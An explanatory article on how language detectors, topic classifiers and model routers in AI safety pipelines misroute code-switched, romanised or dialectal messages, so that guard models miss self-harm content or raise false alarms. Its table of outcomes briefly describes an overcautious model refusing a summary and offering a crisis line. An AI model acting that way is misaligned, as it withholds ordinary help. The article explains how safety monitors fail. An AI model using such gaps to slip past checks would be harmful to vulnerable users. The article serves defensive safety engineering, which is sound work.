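# Upstream Routing Errors in AI Safety Pipelines: Language Detectors, Topic Classifiers and Model Routers

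## What is an upstream routing error?

An upstream routing error is a wrong decision early in an AI product's safety checks that sends a message to an unsuitable filter, policy, model or human reviewer, or to no check at all. Many chatbots and social platforms sort messages before checking them. One program labels the language, another labels the subject, and the labels determine which safety check comes next. When a label is wrong, the message may never reach the filter that would have stopped it.

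Suppose a student in Delhi types this to a chatbot: "Yaar I'm so tired, ab jeene ka mann nahi karta, can you just talk to me for a bit." The Hindi words in the middle mean "I don't feel like living any more", and *yaar* is roughly "mate". Code-switching, the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence, comes naturally to many multilingual people, and the Hindi-English mix is common enough to have its own name, Hinglish. Many people also type Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, its usual script. The message is difficult for software because the only sign of danger is in the Hindi, while the English words on their own describe a tired person who wants company.

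The student is probably writing to a compound AI system, a product in which several models and programs pass content to one another. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group and reserve it for systems that combine large language models (LLMs) with other components. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines it more loosely as any system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. The looser definition suits safety checks better because a platform's moderation chain may contain no LLM.

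*X-Guard* (2025), a published design, gives a realistic route for the message. It starts with a language detector. Language identification (LID) is the automatic labelling of a text with the language or languages of its words. Text labelled as English goes straight to a safety evaluator, while text labelled as another language goes first to a model that translates it into English. The detector also looks for a mixed-language style known from attacks, and the translator works through such text piece by piece. The safety evaluator is a guard model, a model that judges whether a prompt or a response is safe. Guard models commonly return a short label, safe or unsafe, based on a list of risk categories. Several guard models, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, judge both the user's prompts and the chatbot's responses in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark.

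If the detector labels the student's message as Hindi, or as mixed, the translator produces something like "I'm so tired, I don't feel like living any more". The guard model marks that as a self-harm risk, and the chatbot responds seriously and offers a crisis line. But every letter in the message is Latin and most of the words are English, so the detector may well return "English". The translator then doesn't run, and the guard model receives the original text. If the guard model learned little Hindi in Latin letters, it returns "safe", and the chatbot starts a friendly chat about long days.

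A wrong route does not always end that badly. The chatbot's own model may process Hindi well and answer carefully, whatever the guard model's output. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) describes a small router that chooses between an English model and a multilingual one, and either model can correctly handle a message that should have gone to the other.

### Routing errors and filter errors

The guard model misjudged the student's message, but replacing the guard model might not fix the problem. An upstream stage is any component that acts on content before the safety decision and affects how the system makes that decision. In this example, it is the language detector. A routing error is a wrong decision at an upstream stage, while a filter error is a wrong safety verdict from a filter that was the right one for the content. To find out which error caused a miss, an engineer can send the message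 directly to the check it should have received. If that check labels the translated text "unsafe", the filter works and the routing error caused the miss. If it labels the text "safe", better routing would not have prevented the miss.

Engineers measure a check's performance by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of the items it should catch that it does catch. Precision is the share of the items it flags that deserved the flag. In an invented batch, 100 messages need catching. The language detector sends 20 of them to a filter that catches none. The right filter gets the other 80 and catches 72, and it also flags 24 harmless messages. The right filter's precision is 72 out of 96, or 75%. Its recall on what it received is 72 out of 80, or 90%, but the recall of the whole path is only 72 out of 100, or 72%.

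Eight of the 28 misses in that batch are filter errors, and the other 20 are misrouted messages. If the misrouted messages were no harder to catch than the rest, the right filter would have caught 18 of them and missed two, so misrouting caused 18 of the 28 misses.

The distinction is less clear when no suitable filter exists. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a set of safety checks called Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* puts Hindi in the best-supported group for the Standard tier's content filters, but lists "Hindi (Latin script)" only for denied topics, the subjects that a customer has chosen to ban. It also warns that guardrails are "ineffective" with unsupported languages. So even if a detector correctly labelled the student's message as Hindi in Latin letters, there would be no listed content filter to send it to. This gap in coverage becomes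 a routing error if the product passes the message on as though a suitable filter had checked it, when it could have translated the text or held it for a person to review.

### Why products sort messages at all

The simple alternative is to run every check on every message, but that is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, a post about a guard model that reasons from a written policy, reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some launches. The *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes such a model as "time and compute-intensive", so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its in-house version will assess.

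A topic classifier is a fast model that makes this choice by deciding whether content concerns a sensitive subject and needs a closer check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system in which a classifier picks out conversations about biology and sends only those to a slower reasoning model. This is a cascade, a chain of checks in which each later check receives only what the earlier one passed on, so no later check can recover what the first one drops. That is a good reason to set the first check for high recall, as OpenAI did, and to accept that lower precision will sometimes block safe uses.

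A model router also saves resources, by choosing which language model responds to a request. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives a question-answering example in which a classifier estimates how difficult a question is and sends it either to a model on local machines or to a commercial one. Because this classifier estimates only difficulty, it could easily treat a short, plain message from someone in distress as simple.

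Apart from cost and speed, pipelines need routing because filters and reviewers cover only some languages and subjects. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses automation to send posts to reviewers with the right subject and language expertise, according to its *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). A language label alone may be too coarse for this. For content from Mexico, Meta hires Spanish speakers from Mexico rather than Spain, because reviewers need to know local slurs, celebrities and news, according to its *People behind our review teams*. The same problem arises with dialectal text, which is written in a regional or social variety that differs from the standard language, such as Palestinian Arabic or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. A router with a single label for "Arabic" cannot pick out the reviewers who know the Palestinian variety.

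### Five outcomes

A wrong upstream decision can send a message to the wrong filter, policy, model or human reviewer, or to no filter at all. Any of these errors can lead to a miss, where harmful content gets through, or a false alarm, where the system treats harmless content as harmful. A second message to the same chatbot could cause a false alarm: "Kal exam hai, main toh mar gaya, please summarise chapter 4." A Hindi speaker would read the first part as a joke, "exam tomorrow, I'm done for", but "main toh mar gaya" literally means "I have died".

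| Outcome | A miss | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter | An English filter reads the student's night-time message and finds only tiredness. | A filter for formal Hindi takes the exam joke literally and blocks it. |
| No filter | A topic classifier labels the night-time message "small talk", so the self-harm filter never runs. | A crude keyword rule flags *mar gaya*, and the closer check that would have cleared it never runs. |
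| Wrong policy | An age classifier takes a 14-year-old for an adult, and the adult rules allow extreme diet advice. | The classifier takes an adult for a teenager, and the chatbot refuses a question about wine. |
| Wrong model | A router sends the night-time message to a cheap model that reads no Hindi and answers only the English. | A router sends the exam joke to an overcautious model, which offers a crisis line and no summary. |
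| Wrong human reviewer | A threat in Hinglish reaches a reviewer who reads only English and closes the case. | The same reviewer relies on a literal translation of the exam joke and removes it. |

A false alarm can occur under "no filter" because some checks exist to clear content that an earlier, cruder rule has flagged. If one of these checks doesn't run, the content stays flagged.

A wrong policy differs from a missing filter because the check still runs, but with unsuitable rules. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a safety design for small language models, uses separate terms for the two mechanisms. Gating determines whether later checks run, while policy conditioning lets an early decision, such as the classification of a user's intent, select the rules that later checks apply. The design's input check includes a small example of a shortcut, which immediately admits any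 request that matches a list of harmless patterns, whatever the other two input signals would have shown. A later check on the chatbot's output uses its own criterion, so it can still stop a response to a request that should not have been admitted.

The number of safety policies grows as products reach more kinds of users. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced separate policies for teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer who also serves adults has to decide which policy applies to each user. If the product gets a user's age wrong, a guard model can follow its instructions exactly and still return the wrong verdict.

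False alarms can do real harm too. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a mental-health chatbot at a workplace and an employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, a language model writes a reply to suit, and a moment of stress ends in a formal report. The model that wrote the reply did what the crisis label called for. (Neumann and Singh call the build-up of such effects a cascade, a broader use of the word than the chain of checks defined above.)

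### Failing open and failing closed

Any stage will sometimes be unsure or broken. It fails open if it then lets content through unchecked, and it fails closed if it holds the content or checks it more strictly. Computer security experts have long treated failing open as a design weakness. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines it as falling back to a state less secure than other available options. According to MITRE, builders typically choose it to keep the product working with little administration and support. At the least, failing open gives the people in charge a false sense of security.

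Some AI safety software fails open by default. OpenAI's Guardrails library puts checks around a language model. If a check cannot run, for instance because a developer entered an invalid model name, the library by default carries on as if the check had found nothing. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", a confusing name for failing open. A definition from NIST, the US standards institute, helps to explain the name. It says a fail-safe system prevents damage to specified resources when something breaks, but the failure "still might cause a security compromise". The library also has a strict setting, "Fail-Secure Mode", which raises an error instead.

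The strict setting would not have helped the student, because it responds only when a check fails to run, and nothing between the detector and the friendly reply failed to run. A common type of language detector scores each label on its list and returns the one with the highest score, so it returns a label for any text, even when the right one isn't on the list. Here it returned "English", a valid label. The translator skipped the message, as it should for English, and the guard model returned a valid verdict. Nothing in the error log would lead an engineer to the message. The path still failed open, because the message went through without the check it needed.

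To fail closed, such a detector needs an "unknown" label or a minimum score, and someone has to decide what happens to messages that score below the minimum. A minimum score catches only errors with low scores; if the detector gives "English" a high score on the student's message, the message goes through as before. A very high minimum would make people who write in Hinglish wait longer and run into more false alarms than people who write only in English.

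## How does a language detector choose a label?

A typical language detector chooses a label by adding up clues from spelling. Each word and short run of letters counts towards some languages more than others, and the language with the highest total becomes the label. Because the detector does not work out what the text means, it uses little enough computation to run on every message.

Many detectors use fastText, an open-source text classifier from Facebook's research lab that Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLID-v3* that classifiers of this type have become the de facto standard for sorting very large text collections by language. The detector in fastText's *Language identification* (2017) recognises more than 170 languages, takes up less than a megabyte and handles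 thousands of documents per second. Most research on such detectors concerns collecting training text for language models, where wrong labels make the dataset messier. Wrong labels arise in the same way when a detector runs before a safety filter, but they can do more harm there.

### From letters to a label

A fastText detector works in six steps:

1. It splits the text into words at the spaces, and splits each word into overlapping runs of characters, known as character n-grams. With runs of three, "skiing" gives *ski*, *kii*, *iin* and *ing*, plus the whole word. A misspelled word still shares many of its runs with the correct spelling.
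2. It looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each of these pieces, and adds up the vectors within each word.
3. It averages the word vectors to get one vector for the whole text.
4. It compares that vector with a vector for each language, which gives each language a score.
5. It applies softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.
6. It returns the language with the highest number.

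Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, set out the calculation for a text of $T$ words, $w_1$ to $w_T$. In slightly simplified notation:

$$e(w) = f(w) + \sum_{u \in w} g(u) \qquad x = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(w_t)$$

$$s_l = b_l \cdot x \qquad P(l) = \frac{\exp(s_l)}{\sum_{k} \exp(s_k)}$$

Each character run $u$ has a vector $g(u)$, and each language $l$ has a vector $b_l$. Only fairly common words have the extra vector $f(w)$. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. GlotLID, a detector for 1,665 languages, uses runs of two to five characters and vectors of 256 numbers (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023).

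The vectors come from training on sentences that each carry one language label. Training adjusts them to reduce $-\log P(\text{correct label})$, which pushes the correct label's score well above the others. The 176-language fastText model uses hierarchical softmax, which arranges the labels in a tree to save time, while Meta's 218-language model uses plain softmax, according to the model page *fastText lid218e*.

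This example shows the arithmetic for an invented detector with only three languages and the text "so tired yaar", shortened from the student's message. The detector scores the text for each language by averaging the scores of its words, so the table can show what each word contributes.

| Language | so | tired | yaar | Average | After softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0.705 |
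| Hindi in Latin letters | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0.260 |
| Dutch | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.035 |

For English, softmax divides $e^5$, about 148.4, by the sum of $e^5$, $e^4$ and $e^2$, about 210.4, which gives a probability of about 0.71. The detector returns "English". The word *yaar* was strong evidence of Hindi, but averaging diluted that evidence and returning a single label discarded it.

### Where the errors come from

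Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* that a softmax classifier treats its labels as mutually exclusive, so every text should have exactly one. This assumption fails for mixed-language text, such as a sentence that is half Hindi and half English, because no single label is correct.

When a sentence mixes two languages, the detector's second-ranked label isn't reliably the second language. *MaskLID* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) discusses a Turkish sentence that ends with the English words "falling in love at a coffee shop". The detector OpenLID ranked Turkish first, followed by North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Tosk Albanian. English came 15th. The Turkish words gave high scores to languages that resemble Turkish, which pushed English down the list.

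A detector is also limited to a fixed list of labels, such as the 176 language codes in fastText's *Language identification*. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project to build training data in many languages, points out that if a detector has no label for a language, a pipeline will either remove the text or file it under another language. The second version of OpenLID had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic letters but none for Serbian in Latin letters, so it labelled Latin-script Serbian as Bosnian or Croatian. People who inspected one large web collection found that half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian. Fedorova and colleagues also describe "trash bin" languages, such as Ligurian, a regional language of Italy, whose labels collect computer code, broken characters and unsupported languages. Their third version of OpenLID adds a "not a language" label for broken text, but a real language that is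 missing from the list still has no correct label.

Language detectors are often not trained on romanised text, meaning text in Latin letters from a language that usually has another script. A detector that learned Hindi only from Devanagari has never associated the letters in *nahi* with Hindi, so they can only count towards other languages. Burchell and colleagues note that OpenLID's original training data contained no Indian languages in Latin letters. Even a detector with the right label has to handle informal spelling. Radoła and colleagues tested romanised Hindi and Nepali, but they expect less regular systems, such as Arabizi (the informal spelling of Arabic in Latin letters), to be harder.

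Short messages give the detector few clues, so one misleading word can decide the result. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian because *same* and *lady* each scored highest for Norwegian. Burchell's slides, *Language identification for dataset building*, recommend "extreme suspicion" of any text shorter than five to seven tokens (words or pieces of words). Short texts can also be ambiguous. Fedorova, Frydenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-label Scandinavian Language Identification (SLIDE)* that about 5% of all sentences in their test set, and 16% of those with fewer than six words, were valid in more than one Scandinavian language.

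Closely related varieties share so much vocabulary that common words can outweigh the few that distinguish them. Serbian usually has *mleko* for "milk" where Bosnian and Croatian have *mlijeko*, and a human reader would treat that difference as a strong clue. *OpenLID-v3* found that detectors still confused Bosnian with Serbian when a text contained other words that the two share. Unrelated languages can also overlap by accident. In the exam joke, *main* is Hindi for "I", but fastText gives it the same vector as the English word "main". *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) found that, in a huge collection of web pages, half of the text labelled Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, was English that contained the word "essay" at least three times. The letter sequences in "essay" are very common in Oromo.

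Training text adds to all of these problems because it is often much tidier than chat. The 176-language fastText model was trained on Wikipedia, Tatoeba (a collection of example sentences) and SETimes (a news corpus). *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the only training text available for many less widely used languages is religious. A detector trained on a language through the Bible gets very few examples of the slang and misspellings people use with chatbots.

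### Why a high score can mislead

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. About 90% of the messages labeled "English" with a score of 0.9 should be in English. Softmax scores look like probabilities because they are positive and sum to 1, but that doesn't make them calibrated.

The three-language example shows one reason. If the builder removes Hindi in Latin letters from the list, the English score for "so tired yaar" rises from 0.705 to 0.953. With the right label missing, softmax divides the total among fewer labels, so the detector looks more certain even though the evidence for English hasn't changed.

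Doubling all three averages, to 10, 8 and 4, keeps the languages in the same order but raises the English score from 0.705 to 0.879. Training tends to widen the gaps between the averages, because a wider gap on a correctly labelled sentence always lowers the training loss. The resulting scores may be sensible for text similar to the training sentences, but there is no assurance that they will be for Hinglish. With mixed text, it isn't even clear what a calibrated score for a single label would mean.

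*GlotLID*, however, describes its detector's calibration as "acceptable" and gives fastText's scores, which let users discard doubtful text, as one reason for choosing it. But the detector was built for assembling text collections, where users lose little by discarding a doubtful sentence. Radoła and colleagues still list well-calibrated probabilities among the open challenges. They also found that GlotLID's average score for the correct language was 0.98 on whole sentences from a clean test set but only 0.31 on single words from the same set. The meaning of a score of 0.7 therefore depends on the length of the text. It also depends on the language, since a language with a close relative tends to get lower scores even when the label is right. *FineWeb2* sets a separate minimum score for each language for this reason.

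### When a language is rare

Even a detector with excellent test results can produce more wrong labels than correct ones for a rare language. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are in language L. A detector with 99% recall finds 990 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also wrongly labels 999 of the other 999,000 messages as L. Only 990 of the 1,989 messages labelled L are in L, so the detector's precision for L is just under 50%.

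Caswell and colleagues give the general formula, in which $x$ is the share of messages in L, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{xr}{xr + (1-x)f}$$

The same detector gives very different results as the share changes:

| Messages in L, out of 1,000,000 | Found | Wrongly added | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 90.9% |
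| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |
| 100 | 99 | about 1,000 | 9.0% |

Test sets often contain similar amounts of each language, as in the first row, while real traffic may look more like the third. With traffic like that, if a safety pipeline has a separate filter for L, about half of the messages sent to that filter would be in other languages. The ten missed messages are harder to notice because they are among roughly 998,000 that the detector did not label L. An engineer checking those at random would read about 100,000 on average to find one.

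How common a language is can also affect the choice of label. Dent and colleagues built an argument on this in February 2026, in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026). By Bayes' rule, the best label is the language with the largest product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{language}) \times P(\text{language})$$

The detector scores each language by multiplying its likelihood, which is how probable the text would be if the writer were using that language, by its prior, which is how probable the language was before anyone looked at the text. In the paper's example, English has a prior of 0.40 and a rare language has a prior of one in a million. The text is a hundred times more likely under the rare language, with a likelihood of $10^{-2}$ against $10^{-4}$ for English. The detector still chooses English, because its product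 is $4 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 4,000 times the rare language's $10^{-8}$.

Developers often reduce this effect by training the detector on extra examples of rare languages. GlotLID's training raises each language's share to the power of 0.3 before sampling. Applied to the two priors above, this would cut the advantage of English from 400,000 to 1 to about 48 to 1, and the rare language would score slightly higher than English. The adjustment also produces more false positives on the enormous amount of English text.

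Dent and colleagues argue that no single worldwide prior can be right, because people don't encounter languages at their worldwide frequencies. Their example is Louisiana Creole. Only a few thousand people speak it, but speakers and learners use it in many of their posts in dedicated online groups. If English and the rare language in the calculation above each had a prior of 0.5 in such a group, the rare language would be 100 times as likely as English. A detector with no label for Louisiana Creole in effect gives it a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence in the text can overcome. When the researchers entered a Creole sentence in Google Translate, it identified the language as Bambara, which is spoken in West Africa.

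They propose using context from outside the text: its source, the app's language setting, earlier messages in the conversation or a hint from the user. A strict version removes implausible languages from the list, while a softer one raises the prior of likely languages without ruling out the rest. For the student in Delhi, earlier messages in Hinglish would be useful evidence, but the app's language setting could mislead because many people who write Hinglish keep their phones in English. Under the strict version, a misleading setting could exclude Hindi altogether, so the softer version seems better for safety.

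Dent and colleagues argue for the proposal but do not test it with an experiment. They acknowledge that using information about someone's community raises privacy concerns. They also note that fastText has no separate prior to replace, and that limiting it to a few candidate languages can make it behave unpredictably. A detector that models each language separately would be easier to adapt. *What Language is This?* (2026) describes one, UniLID, which lets developers add languages without retraining the rest. But even with a better prior, a detector that can return only one label would not label the student's message correctly.

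### Detectors that return more than one language

The simplest way to get several labels from a softmax detector is to return every language that scores above a chosen threshold. Burchell and colleagues used 0.3, which allows at most three labels because the scores sum to 1. In the invented example, that threshold would still return only English, since Hindi scored 0.260.

The detector MultiLID replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each language, so a high score for English no longer forces down the score for Hindi. It returns the top language, plus a second if its score is far enough above the average for that text. MultiLID found the exact pair more often than the softmax version on Turkish-English text, but did worse on Spanish-English text. Its training data had only one label per sentence, because examples of mixed text are scarce.

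Multi-label detection also suits sentences that belong to several closely related language varieties. *SLIDE* created training data for this efficiently by using a language model to translate each Norwegian, Danish or Swedish sentence into the other Scandinavian languages. If the Danish translation was identical to the original, *SLIDE* added "Danish" to the sentence's labels.

MaskLID, from 2024, uses an ordinary detector to find a second language in a text, with no new training. It first labels the whole text, for instance as Turkish. It then checks each word's scores and hides the words for which Turkish ranks near the top. It runs the detector again on what remains, and repeats these steps until too little text is left or it reaches a set number of rounds. In the coffee-shop sentence, hiding the Turkish words moved English from 15th place to first, with a score of 0.9999.

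MaskLID improved on GlotLID alone but still missed most mixed sentences. Using GlotLID as its detector, it found both languages in 91 of 333 Turkish-English sentences, compared with 4 for GlotLID alone. For Hindi-English, it found both in 29 of 253 sentences, compared with 5. Single borrowed words were a frequent cause of misses. Radoła and colleagues later traced much of the weakness to the word scores, since a detector trained on whole sentences is unreliable on single words. They trained a new detector on both sentences and single words, and replaced MaskLID's repeated hiding of words with a calculation that assigns all the words together. Their system found the exact set of languages in 54% of mixed test sentences, compared with 30% for MaskLID with GlotLID. It took about 25 seconds to process 80 sentences on a desktop computer, which is slow for a check on every chat message.

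A word-level detector labels each word directly, so it can also show where the language changes. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trained one for 111 combinations of language and script. It uses a neural network that takes the surrounding words into account, so in principle it can tell the Hindi *main* from the English one. Training began with about 123 million single-language examples and continued with about 634,000 mixed ones. The second stage raised accuracy per token on one mixed-language benchmark from 54% to 93%. MaskLID scored 34% on the same test. Some of MixLID's training text came from the corpus behind that benchmark, but it also led on another benchmark, by 95% to 48%. Neither test included a language pair with Hindi.

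Labeling individual words requires deciding when a borrowed word counts as a switch, which better software can't settle alone. *Exam*, for example, is an English word that many Hindi speakers also use when speaking Hindi. *Loanword or Switch?* (2026) examines this problem in Kazakh social media posts, which contain many Russian borrowings. A keyword rule had flagged 27,628 posts as mixed, but manual checking confirmed only 460 of them. The researchers then counted established borrowings as Kazakh and kept "mixed" for posts that switch language for a whole clause. This definition would label the student's message mixed, because "ab jeene ka mann nahi karta" is a full clause of Hindi, but it would miss a message in which the only warning was a single Hindi word.

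## How often do detectors misread mixed-language and dialectal text?

The best detectors make only a few errors per hundred on clean text in one language. They make many more on ordinary web pages, and they usually miss one of the languages in a mixed sentence. Nearly all the researchers who have measured this counted wrong labels but did not run a safety filter on the mislabelled text, so their figures show how often a routing error could start, not how often anyone came to harm.

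The kind of labeling error matters as much as the number of errors. If a detector reports a very different language, such as Danish for an English message, the next filter may be unable to process any of the message. If it reports a close relative, such as Bosnian for Serbian, the filter will probably still work, though a human reviewer may lack the local knowledge the case needs. If it reports only one of two languages, as in the student's message, the filter may process only the harmless half.

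### Clean tests overstate accuracy

CommonLID, a benchmark from January 2026, consists of web text that speakers of each language labelled by hand. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues recruited more than eighty annotators, mostly language-technology researchers, and ended up with 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. They ran eight widely used detectors on these lines and on five older test sets. Their main measure is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and reaches 100 only if both are perfect:

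$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table below gives F1 scores on three of the six test sets. Each score is an unweighted average over the languages for which the detector has a label, so Breton counts as much as English. FLORES+ contains professionally translated sentences.

| Detector | FLORES+ (clean text) | Social media | CommonLID (web pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 79.3 |
| fastText, 218 languages | 92.2 | 84.9 | 72.6 |
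| GlotLID | 96.5 | 85.8 | 68.6 |
| OpenLID, second version | 90.4 | 88.7 | 68.0 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 |
| Franc | 80.4 | 66.4 | 61.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 65.5 | 57.8 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 98.0 (one language) | 43.5 |

GlotLID has the best score on clean text, but its score drops 28 points on web pages. CLD2, a Google detector from 2013, does best on CommonLID, perhaps because Google trained it on web pages. But CLD2's score covers 68 languages and GlotLID's covers 96, and the extra languages are probably harder. When the researchers scored all 109 varieties and gave a zero for every missing label, GlotLID scored 60.4 and CLD2 scored 49.5.

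Labelling conventions may explain part of the fall. An annotator could choose "Arabic" or "Egyptian Arabic" for the same line, and the scoring program does not always treat a general label as matching a specific one. The human labels also contain mistakes. In one published example of a GlotLID error, the benchmark lists a headline about China's restrictions on Uyghur religious freedom as Uzbek, but GlotLID labelled it Uyghur. The words appear to be Uyghur, so GlotLID was probably right.

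In other ways the benchmark is easier than chat. Its lines average 215 characters, more than twice the length of the student's message, and the researchers deleted any line shorter than 10 characters. They also used existing detectors to choose the pages for annotation, so text that every detector misses was unlikely to be included.

Replacing the detector with a large language model would not obviously help. On a sample of 15,000 texts from all the test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 on 76 widely supported languages, just behind GlotLID's 93.5. On African languages, it scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the gap may have narrowed. Running such a model on every message would still cost far more than running GlotLID.

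A few months earlier, *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) had found a similar fall with a partly different set of eight detectors. ConLID, which was designed for unfamiliar kinds of text, scored 94.1 on clean translated sentences and 59.2 on tweets. GlotLID's score fell from 93.3 to 71.8. These comparisons do not separate the effect of informal writing from the effect of testing different languages.

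*DIVERS-Bench* also reports scores for only the languages each detector supports, which helps separate the effect of missing labels from other causes of error. GlotLID scored 64.6 on SMOL, a collection of professional translations into less widely used languages. Without the unsupported languages, it scored 87.1, so missing labels caused most of that fall. Its score on tweets stayed at 71.8. The tweets are mainly in the languages of Spain and Portugal, several of which are closely related, so informal spelling and similarity between languages probably both lowered the score.

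Artificial test data can hide errors too. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier detector for 20 South Asian languages written in Latin letters. Its accuracy was 96.0% on test sentences that a program had converted from their usual scripts, but only 80.4% on sentences that people had typed. The program spelled each word the same way every time, as it had in the training data, whereas people's spellings vary. A developer who tested a Hinglish detector on converted text would see about one error in 25 sentences, when the detector might make one in five on text from real users.

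### When the label is an unrelated language

On CommonLID, GlotLID mislabelled a line of football tags, "Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F.", as Banjar, a language of Indonesian Borneo. It also labelled the title of a piano quartet by Fauré as Afrikaans and a Chinese book reference as Hebrew. Much of each line is names, numbers and punctuation, which leaves few ordinary words to identify the language. Chat messages about football or music can look similar.

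The best evidence that this kind of error affects some groups more than others is about a decade old and concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that millions of people in the United States speak. For *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) collected 59.2 million public tweets with locations and matched them to neighbourhood census data. They used a statistical model to identify words typical of areas with many African American residents, then built one set of tweets in language associated with African Americans and another in language associated with white Americans.

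A popular open-source detector, langid.py, labelled 13.2% of tweets in the African American set as non-English, against 7.6% in the other set. The researchers read 300 of the tweets that detectors had labelled non-English and found only three that were clearly in another language, so nearly all of these labels were false.

Short messages are harder for every detector, and the two groups' tweets differed in length, so length could have explained the difference. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, therefore compared 20,000 tweets in four length bands. The gap was widest among tweets of five words or fewer. Twitter's own detector recognised 54.0% of these short tweets as English in the African American set, against 73.7% in the white set. IBM's detector recognised 62.8% against 77.9%, and Microsoft's 87.6% against 94.2%.

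Above 15 words the gaps shrank to a few points, and Twitter's detector did slightly better on the African American set. But short tweets are common: 41.7% of all those in the African American set had five words or fewer. Nor would a minimum score have caught every error. For "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", langid.py returned Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. (*Finna* means "about to".)

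A modest change removed most of the disparity, which arose because langid.py had not learned enough African American English. Blodgett and colleagues kept langid.py but let their own word model overrule it when it returned a language other than English. On new tweets from 2014, this raised recall of English from 80.1% to 99.5% for the African American set and from 96.8% to 99.9% for the white set. These figures assume that every tweet in both sets was English, which manual checks supported.

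These detectors are old, and the sets are based on neighbourhood statistics, so not every writer in the first set speaks the dialect. But other work from the period reached similar conclusions. Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2017) found in *A Dataset and Classifier for Recognizing Social Media English* that detectors did much worse on social media than on standard text, and that dialect was a particular problem even in English. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017) argued in *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification* that detectors systematically miss people who write in minority dialects or in several languages.

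Jurgens and colleagues also examined how detection errors affect a later task, which few others have done. They built a detector for more varied language and used it to find tweets for tracking public health. It substantially increased the number of usable texts from underrepresented groups. A health tracker that discards "non-English" tweets misses the same people's messages as an English safety filter that never receives them, though the study did not test safety.

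Newer evidence on creoles and similar varieties is limited. The CommonLID team used langid.py to remove stray English from their data, but it flagged so much Nigerian Pidgin as English that they had to exempt the language. They also exempted Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Shona and Southern Sotho. The finished benchmark has only two lines of Nigerian Pidgin, too few for an error rate, and no label for Singlish. It includes several hundred lines each of the French-based creoles of Saint Lucia and Réunion, but an average over dozens of languages doesn't show how detectors did on either.

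### When the label is a close relative

Detectors often confuse closely related languages, and a high average score can hide this. Fedorova and colleagues tested detectors on an existing dataset of posts by 123 Twitter users who wrote in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian. Even with many posts from each user, their new detector, OpenLID-v3, recognised only 31% of those who wrote Serbian in Latin letters, and GlotLID recognised 24%. A "Bosnian" label was correct 37% of the time from OpenLID-v3 and 17% of the time from GlotLID. The two detectors never agreed on a user's language, so a pipeline that accepted a label only when both returned it would have accepted none.

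Speakers of these languages mostly understand one another, so the error probably matters more when a platform chooses a human reviewer than when it chooses a filter.

Hindi and Urdu are a similar case, but only in Latin letters. In their usual scripts, detectors can easily tell the two apart, and they reach nearly 99% accuracy on the languages of India. In Latin letters, the two share most of their common words and even their misspellings. A fastText detector that Benton and colleagues trained on standard converted text correctly identified only 60% of the Hindi sentences and 43% of the Urdu ones in an 11-language test.

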